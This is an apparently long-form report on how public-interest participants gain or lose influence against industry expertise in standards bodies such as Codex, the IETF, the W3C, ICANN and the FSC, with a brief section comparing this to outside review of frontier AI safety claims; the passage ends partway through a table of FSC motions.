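# How public members keep influence in standards bodies where industry holds the technical knowledge

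## The five bodies and the problem they share

A standards body writes technical rules for other people's products, such as how much protein baby milk must contain or how two computers set up an encrypted connection. In a multistakeholder body, companies, civil society groups, independent experts and sometimes governments write those rules together. The companies usually know the most about the technology because they build and sell it, which puts the people who speak for the public in a weaker position. Five such bodies have operated long and openly enough for an outsider to check how those people have fared: the Codex Alimentarius Commission (food), the Internet Engineering Task Force or IETF (internet protocols), the World Wide Web Consortium or W3C (the web), ICANN (domain names) and the Forest Stewardship Council or FSC (forestry).

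A meeting in Bonn in November 2005 illustrates the difficulty. The Codex committee on nutrition was revising its 1981 standard for infant formula. ESPGHAN, a European society of specialists in children's digestion and nutrition, had convened researchers from 14 countries to propose limits for each nutrient, and they published their proposals that month as *Global standard for the composition of infant formula* (2005). Patti Rundall, an observer for the International Association of Consumer Food Organizations (IACFO), asked why the researchers' declarations of interest were not public. According to the official record of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, ESPGHAN's observer answered that every expert had filled in a form, and that two independent people had read the forms and found no conflict. The committee added that the UN agencies' own rules for expert consultations did not apply, because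 an outside organisation had convened the group. Maryse Lehners-Arendt, a fellow campaigner, writes in AIMS Journal's *Codex Alimentarius* (2006) that the chair threatened Rundall with a "red card" for raising the matter.

The researchers were not company staff. Company employees attended as observers for trade associations or as members of national delegations. Lehners-Arendt counted eleven US delegates, eight of them from industry, including two from formula makers.

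Laboratories estimate protein by measuring nitrogen and multiplying by a conversion factor. The experts wanted a factor of 6.25 for infant formula, and the International Dairy Federation wanted 6.38 for milk protein. The higher factor yields about 2 per cent more protein on paper from the same nitrogen reading, so a manufacturer could reach a minimum of 1.8 grams of protein per 100 kilocalories with 0.282 grams of nitrogen instead of 0.288. The German dairy industry put the cost of the lower factor at about 80 million euros across Europe, according to DairyReporter's *Business, not science, driving infant milk formulations say doctors* (2006). Both sides cited published science. The federation pointed to a long-established factor for whole milk, and ESPGHAN replied that this factor is too high for the modified milk proteins in formula. A consumer delegate without a background in dairy chemistry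 could do little except choose which side to believe.

The dispute ended a year later in Chiang Mai. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Report of the 28th Session of the Codex Committee on Nutrition* (2006) records that the committee chose a factor of 6.25, while allowing another for a particular product if someone supplies a scientific justification. Consumer and breastfeeding groups had less success with their own proposals. They had asked the committee to look into the safety of soy protein in formula, but when observers raised the matter again, no one in the working group supported them. In Bonn, IACFO had also proposed that makers of medical formulas add optional ingredients only where independently funded research had shown them to be safe and essential. The committee debated this at length but did not change the text.

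### What each body decides, and for whom

Two UN agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization, created Codex in 1963. It sets standards for the composition, safety and labelling of food. Only its members, 188 countries and the European Union, can vote. Other organisations can apply to be observers, who may speak and submit papers. The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Codex Observers* lists 246 observers, 171 of them non-governmental. Committees draft the standards and the full Commission adopts them. Governments need not follow them, but since 1995 World Trade Organization agreements have made them the benchmark in trade disputes, so a country with stricter rules may have to defend those rules. *The Politics of Regulating Foods for Infants and Young Children* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2021) describes this as turning a regulatory floor into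 a ceiling. The campaign network IBFAN (International Baby Food Action Network) disputes that reading of the law but agrees that governments use the standards this way against one another. FNB News' *Codex panel discussions focus on nutrient reference values* (2026) reported that the nutrition committee, meeting in Nuremberg in November 2026, broadly agreed nine principles for a standard on foods for older infants and young children.

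The IETF writes the protocols that move data across the internet, including those that encrypt web traffic. It has no members. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, and participants count as individuals even when an employer pays for their time. Working groups decide by rough consensus, which means they have addressed every serious objection, even if not everyone agrees. The group's chairs judge when it has reached that point, and Iwanska (2025) observes in *Practical guidance to the IETF / IRTF* that this makes them very influential. A steering group then approves or returns the document. IETF standards are voluntary, so their influence depends on adoption. Knodel, Salazar and Ansari (2023), in *A Guide to the Internet Engineering Task Force for Public Interest Advocates*, point to Google, Cisco, Ericsson and Huawei, which run large parts of the internet and invest heavily in the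 standards, and to governments that use them as benchmarks when they buy equipment.

The W3C does similar work for the web, including the language that controls how pages look and the guidelines that make them usable for disabled people. Unlike the IETF, it has fee-paying members, which are companies, universities, charities and public agencies. Working groups can also invite individual experts, who pay nothing. A participant who thinks a draft is seriously wrong can file a formal objection, which the W3C must answer before the standard can advance. Since 2023, a council drawn from the W3C's advisory boards and staff has made the final decision on these objections. W3C standards are voluntary too, and in practice a feature exists on the web once the makers of the main browsers build it.

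ICANN, the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, sets policy on which domain name endings may exist and what duties fall on the companies that sell names under them. CircleID's *Decoding Internet Governance Stakeholders, Part 1* traces its present structure back to 1999 bylaws that gave most places to technical groups. Registries (which run an ending such as .org), registrars (which sell the names), other businesses and non-commercial users now each have their own group. Individual internet users and governments have advisory committees. The board of directors makes the final decision on policy. ICANN's decisions are more binding than those of the IETF or W3C because registries and registrars sign contracts with it, and a registrar that breaks its contract can lose the right to sell names.

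The FSC sets rules for responsible forestry and licenses a label for wood and paper. Over a thousand people and organisations belong to it, from timber companies to Indigenous peoples' organisations. FSC's *Governance* describes three chambers (economic, environmental and social) with equal weight in the General Assembly, the highest authority, which meets every three years. An elected board governs between meetings. Certification is voluntary, and forest owners seek it mainly because buyers such as retailers and publishers want the label. Auditors then check whether they follow the rules.

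### Three kinds of expertise asymmetry

People in all five bodies complain that industry "knows more". The complaint covers at least three gaps, and a remedy for one can fail to help with another. In this report, "expertise asymmetry" means a lasting gap between members in technical skill, private data, or the staff time to use either.

Skill is the most visible gap. To object usefully to a draft protocol, a person has to understand what it would let a network operator learn about a user. Iwanska notes that IETF discussions are in English and often require programming ability and a grasp of jargon. A standards body or a charity can close this gap by training people or hiring someone who already has the skill. The gap may also be smaller than it looks, since Knodel and colleagues list contributions that need no programming, such as collecting use cases, setting out requirements and editing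 text. They concede, however, that some IETF regulars regard non-technical interventions as shallow.

Private information is different because training cannot supply it. The ESPGHAN experts in Bonn probably knew as much about infant nutrition as anyone present. But when the US delegation asked for higher upper limits, arguing that American formula had long contained more of certain nutrients, the experts could not check the claim from the published literature alone. Their observer asked for the underlying data, including whether the figures were measured or calculated, at what point in the product's shelf life, how many samples they were based on, and how much they varied. The formula makers' association, whose members held the figures, offered worldwide data on the levels then in use. The remedy for private information has to be disclosure, whether required or negotiated, or tests run by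 someone other than the company.

Capacity is the most obvious of the three gaps and perhaps the hardest to fix. A consumer group with a skilled employee and full access to the data may still lose because that employee can attend only two meetings out of twelve. Lehners-Arendt's organisation, a European network of childbirth associations, sends written comments to Codex committees whose meetings it cannot afford to attend. At the IETF, a single standard takes from six months to more than two years, and Knodel and colleagues warn that much of the persuading happens in corridors. Iwanska counted 129 active IETF working groups in August 2025 and advises civil society organisations to choose among them carefully. Money and staff help, as does a process that requires less attendance.

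Confusing these problems wastes effort. A travel grant does not give anyone access to a company's test files, and a charity with one scientist that receives ten thousand pages of results has mostly exchanged a lack of information for a lack of capacity to analyse it. Some disadvantages also come from rank rather than expertise. AIMS Journal complains that non-governmental organisations at Codex speak only after the country delegates have finished, and being better informed would not let them speak sooner.

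### Public members, influence and capture

A public member is a participant who speaks for users, consumers, workers, the environment or the public and has no commercial stake in the outcome. Being a "non-governmental organisation" does not establish that independence, since Codex puts trade associations in the same category as consumer groups. Boatwright and colleagues classified consumer organisations sponsored by industry as industry observers in their study. Professional societies are harder to place. IBFAN argued in 2024 that companies weaken Codex standards by channelling money through health professionals' bodies, and it named ESPGHAN. However, ESPGHAN opposed the dairy federation over the conversion factor and argued for a far lower ceiling on iron than the one American manufacturers followed. It is safest to treat such a society as an expert participant while recognising that it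 is fair to ask about its funding, which is roughly what Rundall was doing.

Influence means a change in a decision or its text that would not have happened without the member, so attendance alone does not count. The Bonn record has a fairly clear example. While finishing a separate standard on cereal foods for infants, the committee added a reference to a hygiene code for baby food on a proposal from the International Lactation Consultant Association. A second example from the same week is less clear. The observer for Europe's coeliac societies proposed that formula contain only precooked or gelatinised starch, and the committee accepted, but ESPGHAN had already recommended the same thing, so the societies may have changed nothing. They also asked that the starch be naturally free of gluten. The committee refused this in 2005 but wrote it into the standard in 2006, and the minutes do not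 record who changed its mind.

Capture is a body's steady preference for the interests of those it governs over the purpose it was set up for, so a single standard is weak evidence for or against it. On the infant formula standard, the verdict would depend on the nutrient. The dairy federation mostly lost on protein. The United States got the figure it wanted for linoleic acid, a fat, although the experts thought even a lower limit was too generous. The committee entered that figure only as guidance, not as a firm maximum. On vitamin C, the Americans asked for 100 milligrams and got 70. On iron, the committee could not agree on an upper limit and left it to national authorities. A count of industry seats is also weak evidence, since companies can hold many seats and still lose.

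### The case for and against industry's large role

Companies have to carry out the rules, and some of what they know exists nowhere else. The US delegation explained in Bonn that formula makers cannot hit a nutrient value exactly because the natural content of milk and soy varies, vitamins decay on the shelf, and test methods differ in precision. It also noted that some countries treat the number on the label as a minimum at the end of shelf life, while others treat it as an average. Paediatricians setting limits from clinical evidence might well overlook these things. The committee's vitamin C limit eventually included a footnote on losses over shelf life in liquid formula. Industry's involvement matters even more where standards are voluntary, because a protocol that no large operator wants to run protects no one. QUIC, a way of carrying web traffic that the IETF standardised, began inside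 Google, which had tested it at scale before engineers elsewhere argued over the details.

Too little industry participation can also be a problem. Mark Datysgeld, who sits on the ICANN council that makes domain name policy, argues in the CircleID article that hosting companies and content delivery networks are largely missing from internet standards bodies, even though people who complain about harmful sites are told to contact the hosting provider.

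Companies, however, attend for commercial reasons. Knodel and colleagues write that a firm's real return on its investment in the IETF is specifications that fit its own patents and technology. In the formula case, two paediatricians, Berthold Koletzko and Raanan Shamir, objected in the *British Medical Journal* that the Americans wanted no upper limit set below the levels in products already on sale, even where nobody had systematically studied whether those levels were safe. A committee that accepts that reasoning treats current levels as safe because they are already in use. *Baby food industry interference with infant feeding international regulation* cites several earlier studies that report food industry influence on Codex, mainly in the committees on infant formula, labelling and additives. The problem may also start well before the meeting. Helfer, Henke-Ciążyńska and Boyle (2025)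 argue in *Commercial influences on infant and young child feeding* that formula companies fund biased research and pay for the education of the clinicians who later advise on the rules.

Critics of this kind often have their own cause, and many are campaigners. Still, a manufacturer's objection can be both correct and self-serving, as the point about shelf life probably was. Boatwright and colleagues found that industry and civil society both appealed to science when they argued over formula for older babies, so scientific language does not show whether an objection is sound. A public member needs some way to tell a real technical constraint from a convenient one, and the three asymmetries make that difficult.

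### Why a frontier AI safety claim raises the same problem

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A safety claim is a developer's statement that a model, used in a specified way, keeps a particular risk below a stated level. For example, a company might claim that its chatbot, with its filters on, gives a beginner no meaningful help in making a biological weapon. Some organization has to decide whether to believe such claims.

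Anyone on that body would face all three gaps. Interpreting the claim takes skill, because the evidence consists of tests whose results depend on how hard the testers tried to get dangerous answers out of the model. The developer holds the model, the records of its training and any tests that went badly. The work also recurs with each new model, so a small organisation could examine one claim thoroughly only to find that the company had already replaced the product. The position is worse than in Bonn in one respect, because any laboratory can buy a tin of formula and measure what is in it, but a model that runs on its developer's servers can change without an outsider noticing.

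## Telling influence from attendance

In Bonn, eight of the eleven US delegates came from industry, and the Americans still did not get the vitamin C limit they asked for. Critics of standards bodies cite headcounts like this more than any other evidence because participant lists are public and easy to count. Influence is harder to show because nobody can rerun a meeting without one of its members. A researcher can get closer to showing it in four steps: count the people, count the roles they hold, trace who proposed each change to the text, and compare the final text with what each side first asked for. Each step misses something, and the later ones take more work and need better records.

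### Counting people

Boatwright and colleagues took the published participant lists for the five meetings that the Codex nutrition committee held from 2015 to 2019 and sorted everyone by employer. Food companies and their associations supplied 28.5 per cent of the people in national delegations, an average of 63 per meeting. Civil society groups supplied 1.1 per cent, an average of between two and three people per meeting. Among observers, industry made up 70.8 per cent and independent non-governmental organisations 13.8 per cent. Adding the study's yearly figures for delegations and observers gives industry 741 of 1,706 places over the five meetings, about 43 per cent, and civil society 95, under 6 per cent.

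The paper reports that 74 countries sent delegations in which industry held at least half the places. This figure cannot be for a single meeting, since an average of 68 delegations came each year and many had no industry members. The yearly figures add up to 340 delegations, so 74 is most likely the total across all five meetings, or 22 per cent of delegations (about fifteen a year). If 74 is instead the number of different countries that did this at least once, the share of delegations would be 22 per cent or more.

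The World Health Organization (WHO) paid for the study, and its guidance was central to one of the disputes the study covers. According to the paper, WHO had no part in the research, and anyone can recount the delegate lists. The classification of delegates is less reliable. In 2019 Vietnam listed eleven delegates without naming their employers. An internet search identified five of them as industry staff, which brought industry to 12 of Vietnam's 21 delegates, and five others remained unidentified. Missing employer information probably leads to an undercount of industry delegates.

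A second study, *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health* (Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024), repeated the exercise for the Codex food labelling committee while it wrote guidelines on front-of-pack nutrition labels between 2016 and 2023. Industry supplied 84.2 per cent of observers and public health groups 12.2 per cent. But industry made up 16.1 per cent of national delegations, well below its share in the nutrition committee. Bloomberg Philanthropies funded the study as part of a programme on ultra-processed food.

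Xavier, Rocha and Cortiz (2025), in *Who shapes Web standards?*, analysed the membership lists that the W3C published for all its groups in July 2024. In the groups restricted to W3C members, staff and invited experts, which include the working groups that write the standards, half of all representatives came from 20 of 397 organisations. (The 397 probably include the employers of some invited experts, because only 303 member organisations had anyone in a group.) Across all groups, including those that anyone can join, Google had 693 people, three times as many as Microsoft in second place, and companies with more than 250 employees supplied 69 per cent of member organisations' representatives. The last figure is approximate because a language model sorted the organisations into sectors, and it was right for 87 per cent of the 60 that the researchers checked by hand.

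Even accurate headcounts are an incomplete measure of influence. A name on a W3C list shows only that an organisation signed someone up, and that person may never have spoken. Extra people do not bring extra votes at the W3C, where each organisation has one, or in the FSC, where each chamber holds a third of the vote regardless of its size. Totals can also hide large differences between groups. Xavier and colleagues found that most organisations concentrate on one subject, and that accessibility has its own cluster of groups, mostly separate from the browser and advertising work where the biggest companies are strongest. A disability charity may therefore face a different mix of people than the overall figures suggest.

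The make-up of a delegation does not reliably predict its position either. Kenya's 2017 delegation included industry representatives but still spoke against the marketing practice that formula companies wanted to protect. Burkina Faso and Mali sent only government staff in 2019 and gave up their stricter position. The 1.1 per cent figure understates what civil society groups did, because the few that attended helped lower-income countries write their statements. Counting organisations can also overstate the number of separate voices. Baby Milk Action's *IBFAN and partner NGOs at the CODEX Food Labelling Committee* (2019) was written by a campaigner who mentions representing a European network of childbirth associations that week while working with the IBFAN team.

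### Counting roles

Much of what a committee argues over comes from the few people who write the drafts. At Codex, the drafters are often the countries that lead electronic working groups, which collect comments between meetings and send the committee a recommended text. In 2010, New Zealand proposed revising the committee's standard for follow-up formula, the milk formula sold for babies over six months old, and later chaired the working group.

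The position mattered when opinion was divided. In 2018 the working group split almost evenly over whether the standard should describe milk drinks for one- to three-year-olds as breast-milk substitutes, a label that would strengthen the case for restricting their marketing. The group had favoured leaving the phrase out in an earlier round, and New Zealand recommended doing so. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Report of the Forty-first Session of the Codex Committee on Nutrition* (2020), another definition, describing the drinks as functioning "as a substitute for either breast milk or other milks", had considerable support at the meeting but no consensus. The committee followed the working group and left the question open, adding a footnote that some countries regulate the drinks as breast-milk substitutes.

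Knowing who held a role does not reveal how they used it. New Zealand had a commercial reason to favor dairy, and Boatwright and colleagues list it among the members that argued for dairy interests on protein. But in 2019 its delegate also revived a wording on sweetness that health-minded delegations preferred, and the committee adopted most of it. This is hard to read as neutrality, since the wording restricted only drinks made without milk protein, which compete with dairy. A researcher would need to compare many recommendations by many chairs to say much about the effect of the chair.

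Xavier and colleagues concede that writing, editing and chairing may matter as much as numbers at the W3C, but they did not count those roles. They cite a 2016 analysis of who edits W3C standards, which found that organisations based in the United States dominated, though universities and small companies also took part. A W3C editor's group has to agree to the text, so a list of editors probably overstates what any one of them could decide alone.

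### Tracing one clause: "cross-promotion"

The third step needs a particular piece of text, and the follow-up formula standard contains a well-documented one. Formula brands often sell a range in similar tins, numbered 1 for newborns, 2 from six months and 3 from a year. Where the law forbids advertising infant formula, a company can still promote the 1 by advertising the 2 or the 3. WHO and UNICEF call this practice cross-promotion. Their note on it cites a British study in which 41 per cent of pregnant women reported seeing advertisements for infant formula, although companies were advertising only follow-up formula.

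In 2016 WHO issued guidance against cross-promotion, and health groups and several lower-income countries tried to bring that guidance into the Codex standard. Helen Keller International, a nutrition charity, submitted evidence of cross-promotion in Cambodia, Nepal, Senegal and Tanzania. Kenya and Tanzania reported that similar labels had led people to feed babies the wrong product. The United States replied that Codex had no definition of the term and that a ban could create a barrier to trade. The European Union wanted products to be easy to tell apart by their text, images and colours, but the formula makers' association objected that such a rule would be subjective.

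The health side won the next dispute. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's record of the 2018 session, the nutrition committee added to the draft a statement that cross-promotion was not allowed on the label. Some delegations argued that this exceeded the committee's mandate, and the chair answered that the statement would apply only to the label.

The draft then went to the food labelling committee, which has to endorse labelling clauses in other committees' standards. At its May 2019 meeting in Ottawa, the committee sent the sentence back for more discussion, and both sides reported this as a success. Baby Milk Action wrote that the United States and others had tried and failed to delete the sentence. *Codex delays problematic work on front of package labeling*, from the US dairy industry association IDFA, announced that there would be no general prohibition on cross-promotion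 and mentioned IDFA's campaign against endorsing the term. Both accounts are accurate, but only the industry's correctly indicated what would happen later.

At the nutrition committee's next session, in Düsseldorf that November, supporters of the ban argued that WHO documents already contained a definition and that the committee could put it in a footnote. Opponents wanted to delete the sentence or describe the practice without using the term. Australia offered alternative wording. Boatwright and colleagues count eleven delegations, among them Burkina Faso, Mali, Kenya, Norway and Switzerland, that moved from supporting the ban to accepting its removal "in the spirit of compromise". The committee replaced the sentence with a rule that the labelling of follow-up formula must not refer to the other formulas, "including numbers, text, statements, or images of these products". Someone proposed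 changing "refer" to "resemble", which would have covered lookalike tins more plainly, but the committee kept the original word.

Both clauses are in the final text of the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Standard for Follow-up Formula for Older Infants and Product for Young Children* (2023), which bans references to other formulas and requires the product to be distinct in its text, images and colours. The ban came from Australia, according to both Boatwright and colleagues and the campaigners. The distinctness requirement closely follows the EU's position and was kept despite the formula makers' objection. WHO's term and definition are gone, but the health side did gain wider coverage. The 2018 ban covered only the "label", while the 2023 rule covers "labelling", as supporters of the ban had asked, and Codex defines labelling to include material displayed near the food to promote its sale.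 It is still arguable whether a plain "2" on a tin refers to the "1" beside it on the shelf.

Even a well-documented case leaves gaps. The official record of the Düsseldorf meeting mostly attributes arguments to "members", "a delegation" or "an observer", so the names above come largely from other accounts, some of them partisan. Baby Milk Action's *Exporting countries put trade before the health of the planet and children* calls the debate confused and unfairly chaired, but nobody can check this against the record. Boatwright and colleagues could not get full minutes, and they do not know whether the eleven delegations changed their minds because of the labelling committee, the Australian wording or conversations outside the room. The word "numbers" in the adopted rule fits Helen Keller International's complaint about 1, 2 and 3, but the record does not show where the drafters got it.

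Companies and campaigners also help governments with their statements, so a proposal can enter a meeting under someone else's name. Other influence can't be traced through proposals, such as the IETF human rights group's effort to change how authors think about users before they draft a protocol.

### Comparing the result with the opening positions

The last step is to compare the adopted text with what each side wanted at the start. The table does this for five disputes over follow-up formula and drinks for young children, using the positions that Boatwright and colleagues collected and the text that Codex adopted in 2023. Boatwright and colleagues group governments loosely, by the argument each made, so the European Union and Canada appear on both sides.

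| Dispute | Health side wanted | Commercial side wanted | Adopted in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-promotion | A ban using WHO's term | No use of the term | A narrower ban on labelling that refers to other formulas |
| World Health Assembly resolution behind WHO's guidance | A citation in the standard | No reference | A general mention of Assembly resolutions as possible guidance |
| Drinks for ages one to three | Described as breast-milk substitutes | Not described that way | No position, with a footnote on national rules |
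| Sugar in those drinks | Tight limits on sweet taste | No specific ban on sucrose or fructose, and a higher carbohydrate ceiling | No added sucrose or fructose; the higher ceiling only for lower-protein drinks, if national authorities permit it |
| Evidence for formula below the normal protein minimum | Assessment independent of manufacturers | "Scientifically substantiated" instead of "clinically evaluated" | Assessment by a public authority on clinical evidence |

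The commercial side got most of what it wanted on the three marketing questions, and the health side got most of what it wanted on the two composition questions. A plausible reason is that industry was divided on composition, where dairy producers and other manufacturers openly disagreed about protein, but showed no such split over marketing. Opponents could also argue that marketing was outside the committee's mandate, which was hard to argue about sugar. Attendance does not explain the difference, because the same people attended for all five disputes.

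The parties' own verdicts were less mixed. IBFAN's *Codex green-lights wasteful, sweetened, Ultra-Processed drinks for older babies* condemned the standard, while NutraIngredients' *Codex sets global standards for child formula* (2024) reported that an industry body had called on the EU to adopt it. Support for adoption in November 2023 was unanimous, but the Codex Alimentarius Commission (2023) noted reservations from Costa Rica, the European Union, Norway, Panama, Switzerland and the United States, a list that included members from both sides of the labelling dispute.

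This comparison can mislead if a side opens by asking for more than it expects to get, because an ordinary compromise then looks like a defeat. It also leaves out anything people didn't ask for because it seemed hopeless. Even when a result matches a request, the request may not have caused it. In Bonn, for example, the experts had already made the coeliac societies' proposal on starch.

*Public Participation in ICANN*, by Palfrey, Chen and colleagues, is the best-known comparison of this kind, and it shows how much the choice of material matters. The researchers downloaded about 100,000 postings from ICANN's mailing lists and public forums in 2003. For four board decisions, they classified the forum comments as for or against and checked whether the board had gone the same way. They drew a random sample where there were more than 400 comments, and handled the most frequent posters separately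 because 1 per cent of users had written 35 per cent of the forum's content.

The researchers found little connection between public comments and four decisions by ICANN's board. In 2000 a proposed .law ending had 158 comments in favour and one against, but it failed the board's technical and financial screening. The winning bid for .biz had one comment in favour and four against. In 2002 VeriSign, which ran .com and .net, asked to sell places in a queue for names about to expire. Of the comments sampled, 205 opposed the idea and 23 supported it, but the board approved it by 11 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. The fourth decision reformed ICANN's structure and ended the direct election of some directors by internet users. All 46 comments on the president's plan opposed it, but the board went ahead. The researchers concluded that staff advice and ICANN's supporting organisations, the bodies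 where industry and other groups develop policy, carried more weight than the public comment forums.

Andrew McLaughlin, ICANN's chief policy officer until June 2002, replied that the study had examined the wrong place. In his account, ICANN makes policy by deliberation inside the supporting organisations and never expected the forums to be representative. He added that three of the four decisions applied existing policy to competing bids or proposals, so most commenters had a stake in the result. A tally also gives a careful objection the same weight as a slogan. He compared the study to calling television a failure because one programme failed.

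McLaughlin was defending his former employer, but much of this is right. Palfrey and colleagues had themselves said that leaving out the supporting organisations was the main limitation of their work. Their account of the VeriSign case also supports his point about interested parties, because registrars that stood to lose money had urged their supporters to post. But his defence is weakest in that case, because the council of the supporting organisation for domain names, the kind of body he said the board should listen to, had also recommended rejecting VeriSign's plan. The board overruled it because, it said, users might otherwise lose a beneficial service.

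A tally of opinions can miss influence, as the reform case shows. The board credited public comments with several changes to the plan, including an advisory committee for individual users. A count of comments for and against would show no influence, because the reform passed. Tracing the text would suggest a little influence, or perhaps none, since the president's original plan had already mentioned the possibility of such a committee. Voting records add little. Palfrey and colleagues found that 597 of the board's 723 resolutions passed without a dissenting vote, so any real disagreement over those must have come earlier.

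### Asking the participants

Interviews can reveal some of what the documents leave out. Jongen and Scholte (2022), in *Inequality and legitimacy in global governance*, interviewed 467 people who regularly took part in ICANN, including all 30 board members from 2015 to 2018, 132 staff and 305 participants from its various constituencies. They asked who had more influence and converted the answers to a scale from 0 (no inequality) to 3 (the most possible). The advantage of fluent English speakers over others averaged 2.21, and that of the global North over the South averaged 2.18. Race, age and gender scored between 1.1 and 1.4. Some respondents said that people with weaker English hesitated to take the microphone and had less chance of leading a working group, which links this inequality to the roles counted above.

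These perceptions of inequality had almost no connection with people's confidence in ICANN, except where the inequality was between regions. Even people on the losing side of an inequality, who tended to see it as larger or more troubling, did not generally trust ICANN less because of it. They seemed to judge ICANN more on things like accountability and whether it solved problems. So a body cannot take its participants' confidence as evidence that influence is evenly spread. Jongen and Scholte expect that insiders who see the inequality but keep their confidence will not press hard to change it.

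The survey's scored questions covered language, region, race, age and gender, but not whether companies had more influence than non-commercial users, so it cannot show whether the complaint public members make most often is justified. It also sampled only people who had attended at least three of nine meetings, which excluded anyone who could not afford to come or who had come once and given up. One respondent said that people without English "don't show up". The researchers suspect that the people missing from the sample would have reported larger inequalities.

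## Dividing seats and votes

Much of the inequality that Jongen and Scholte's respondents described at ICANN was informal, such as who feels able to take the microphone. Seats and votes, by contrast, can be set in a body's rules. Codex lets public members speak but gives them no vote. ICANN's founders reserved board seats for ordinary internet users, but ICANN abolished those seats four years later. At the FSC, environmental and social groups together hold two thirds of the vote, although they have less control than that share suggests.

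### Codex: a voice without a vote

Observers at Codex cannot vote, whether they represent trade associations or civil society groups. However, governments include company staff in national delegations, which do vote, far more often than they include members of civil society groups.

An observer's proposal needs a government to take it up, which is why the request on soy protein failed. Observers also have little to bargain with, because they cannot promise a vote on one clause in return for help with another, or delay a text until someone deals with their point.

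Observers have even fewer rights at the FSC than at Codex. The rules of procedure for the FSC's latest assembly give them "neither voice nor vote" (FSC, 2025). But a campaign group that wants a vote can apply to become an FSC member, which it cannot do at Codex.

### ICANN: seats for users, and their removal

ICANN gave users a far larger share of seats when it started in 1998. According to GISWatch's *Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN)*, the original bylaws set aside nearly half of the board for directors representing individual users and the other half for the emerging domain name and address industry. Governments other than the United States could only advise. The founders expected users, rather than governments, to represent the public interest.

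Users then elected fewer directors than promised, choosing five of nineteen in a worldwide online vote in autumn 2000 (Palfrey 2004, *The End of the Experiment*). Two groups studied the result, one of ICANN participants and the other of outside academics and charities. Both recommended changes but would have kept a partly elected board. Stuart Lynn, ICANN's president, proposed a more drastic reform in February 2002. The board adopted a version of it that year, despite unanimous opposition in its comment forum.

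Lynn and his supporters argued that an online election could not represent the world's internet users, because the only voters were people who had heard about it and signed up, and an organised campaign could decide the result for a whole region. They preferred a committee that would choose directors with the public interest in mind. Palfrey also had little faith in the elections. He thought that ICANN's narrow technical job did not suit mass participation, and that its structure was too obscure for most people to work out how to contribute.

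The reformers fairly objected that the voters had selected themselves, but so had the companies in ICANN's supporting organisations, and they kept their seats. An unrepresentative electorate was a reason to run a better election or to choose user directors in some other way. Instead, users went from five directors to one non-voting liaison. A nominating committee chose eight of the fifteen voting directors, and the supporting organisations chose six.

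The council that makes domain name policy tilted further towards industry. According to GISWatch, members from the registries and registrars had two votes each, while all other members had one, including those from the non-commercial users' group, the only civil society group on the council. Users regained a single voting seat on the board in 2010.

ICANN could easily remove the user seats because the board had the power to rewrite the bylaws, and five directors out of nineteen were too few to block the change. An FSC chamber could block a similar change, because a majority of its own members would have to approve taking away its share of the vote.

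### The FSC's arithmetic

FSC's environmental, social and economic chambers each hold a third of the vote. FSC splits each chamber into a northern and a southern half of equal weight, and within each half organisations share 90 per cent of the vote and individuals 10 per cent. Article 13 of FSC's *Statuts* (2026), the current statutes in French, gives every member one vote, weighted by chamber, by northern or southern half, and by whether the member is an organisation or an individual. Each chamber also elects four of the board's twelve directors, according to FSC UK's *Global Governance & Staff*.

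Suppose the environmental chamber has a hypothetical 200 northern organisations and 50 southern ones. Each half of the chamber has a sixth of the total vote, or 16.7 per cent, and organisations hold nine tenths of that, or 15 per cent. Each northern organisation therefore has 15 ÷ 200 = 0.075 per cent of the total vote, while each southern one has 15 ÷ 50 = 0.3 per cent, four times as much. If the northern half also has 100 individual members, they share its remaining 1.67 per cent, about 0.017 per cent each, so one southern organisation has as much voting weight as 18 northern individuals.

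Recruiting more members is a poor tactic because the economic chamber's share of the vote is fixed at a third. If fifty more northern timber companies joined, each northern company's vote would shrink.

A motion has to pass three tests, which the 2025 rules of procedure quote from clause 23 of the statutes:

- Members with more than half of the voting power in each chamber must take part.
- More than half of the votes cast in each chamber must be in favour.
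- Two thirds of all the votes cast must be in favour.

Abstentions count towards turnout but not towards either share of the vote. FSC used the same thresholds in 2022. Members amended the statutes in October 2025. They passed governance motions on membership, conduct, terminology and online meetings, but rejected one that would have adjusted the voting percentages of individuals and organisations.

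Suppose a motion gets 90 per cent in both the environmental and social chambers and 45 per cent in the economic chamber. If the chambers' votes have equal weight, the average is 75 per cent, which is over two thirds, but the motion still fails because the economic chamber voted against it.

The FSC requires 66.66 per cent of the overall vote to pass a motion. If two chambers voted entirely in favour and the economic chamber entirely against, the motion would have 66.67 per cent, so without the chamber test the two chambers could overrule industry. With the test, any group holding half the votes in one chamber, a sixth of the total, can block a motion that everyone else supports. The northern members of the economic chamber could do this by voting together.

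The two-thirds test stops a different kind of motion, one with lukewarm support everywhere. A motion with 60 per cent in every chamber fails.

FSC's *Voting at the GA 2025* presents this need for agreement between chambers as what distinguishes the FSC from other schemes. The requirement protects campaign groups and industry from each other on the same terms. A veto keeps the existing rule in force, so which side benefits on a given issue depends mostly on what that rule is.

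### Bali, 2022

In October 2022, the FSC's assembly in Bali voted to change one of its oldest rules, which barred certification of plantations on land cleared of natural forest after 1994. Motion 37, which came from the board, moved the cut-off date to 2020. Earthsight, a group that investigates illegal logging, treats this as a surrender to the pulp and paper companies that had pressed for it for years, in *Key changes blocked by industry at “make or break” FSC meeting in Bali*. The Rainforest Action Network, which campaigned against the motion, warned that it would let in two Indonesian paper companies that had together cleared over two million hectares of rainforest.

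However, Earthsight reports that the motion won a large majority in all three chambers, including 90 per cent of the environmental chamber, and that many environmental groups were keener on it than companies were. These groups reasoned that a company outside the FSC has no reason to compensate the communities it harmed, but the FSC can require compensation from a company that wants its label. According to Earthsight, people who make this argument admit that companies could use the change to look responsible before they make real progress on repair.

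FSC's *Shaping solutions for resilient forests* briefly summarizes the assembly's aims, such as strengthening forest stewardship and defining the FSC's value "on global agendas", but does not discuss the conversion vote. The case for readmitting companies is clearer in FSC's *Voices from the General Assembly* (2025), which describes a remedy framework under which repair of past harm depends on the consent and leadership of the people affected.

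Earthsight gives figures for four other motions, all of which appear among the failures in FSC's *Motions Outcome*.

| Motion | Environmental chamber | Economic chamber | Overall | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37: move conversion date to 2020 | 90% for | Large majority for | No figure given | Passed |
| 30: mandatory tracking of certified wood | 90% for | 46% for | 74% | Failed |
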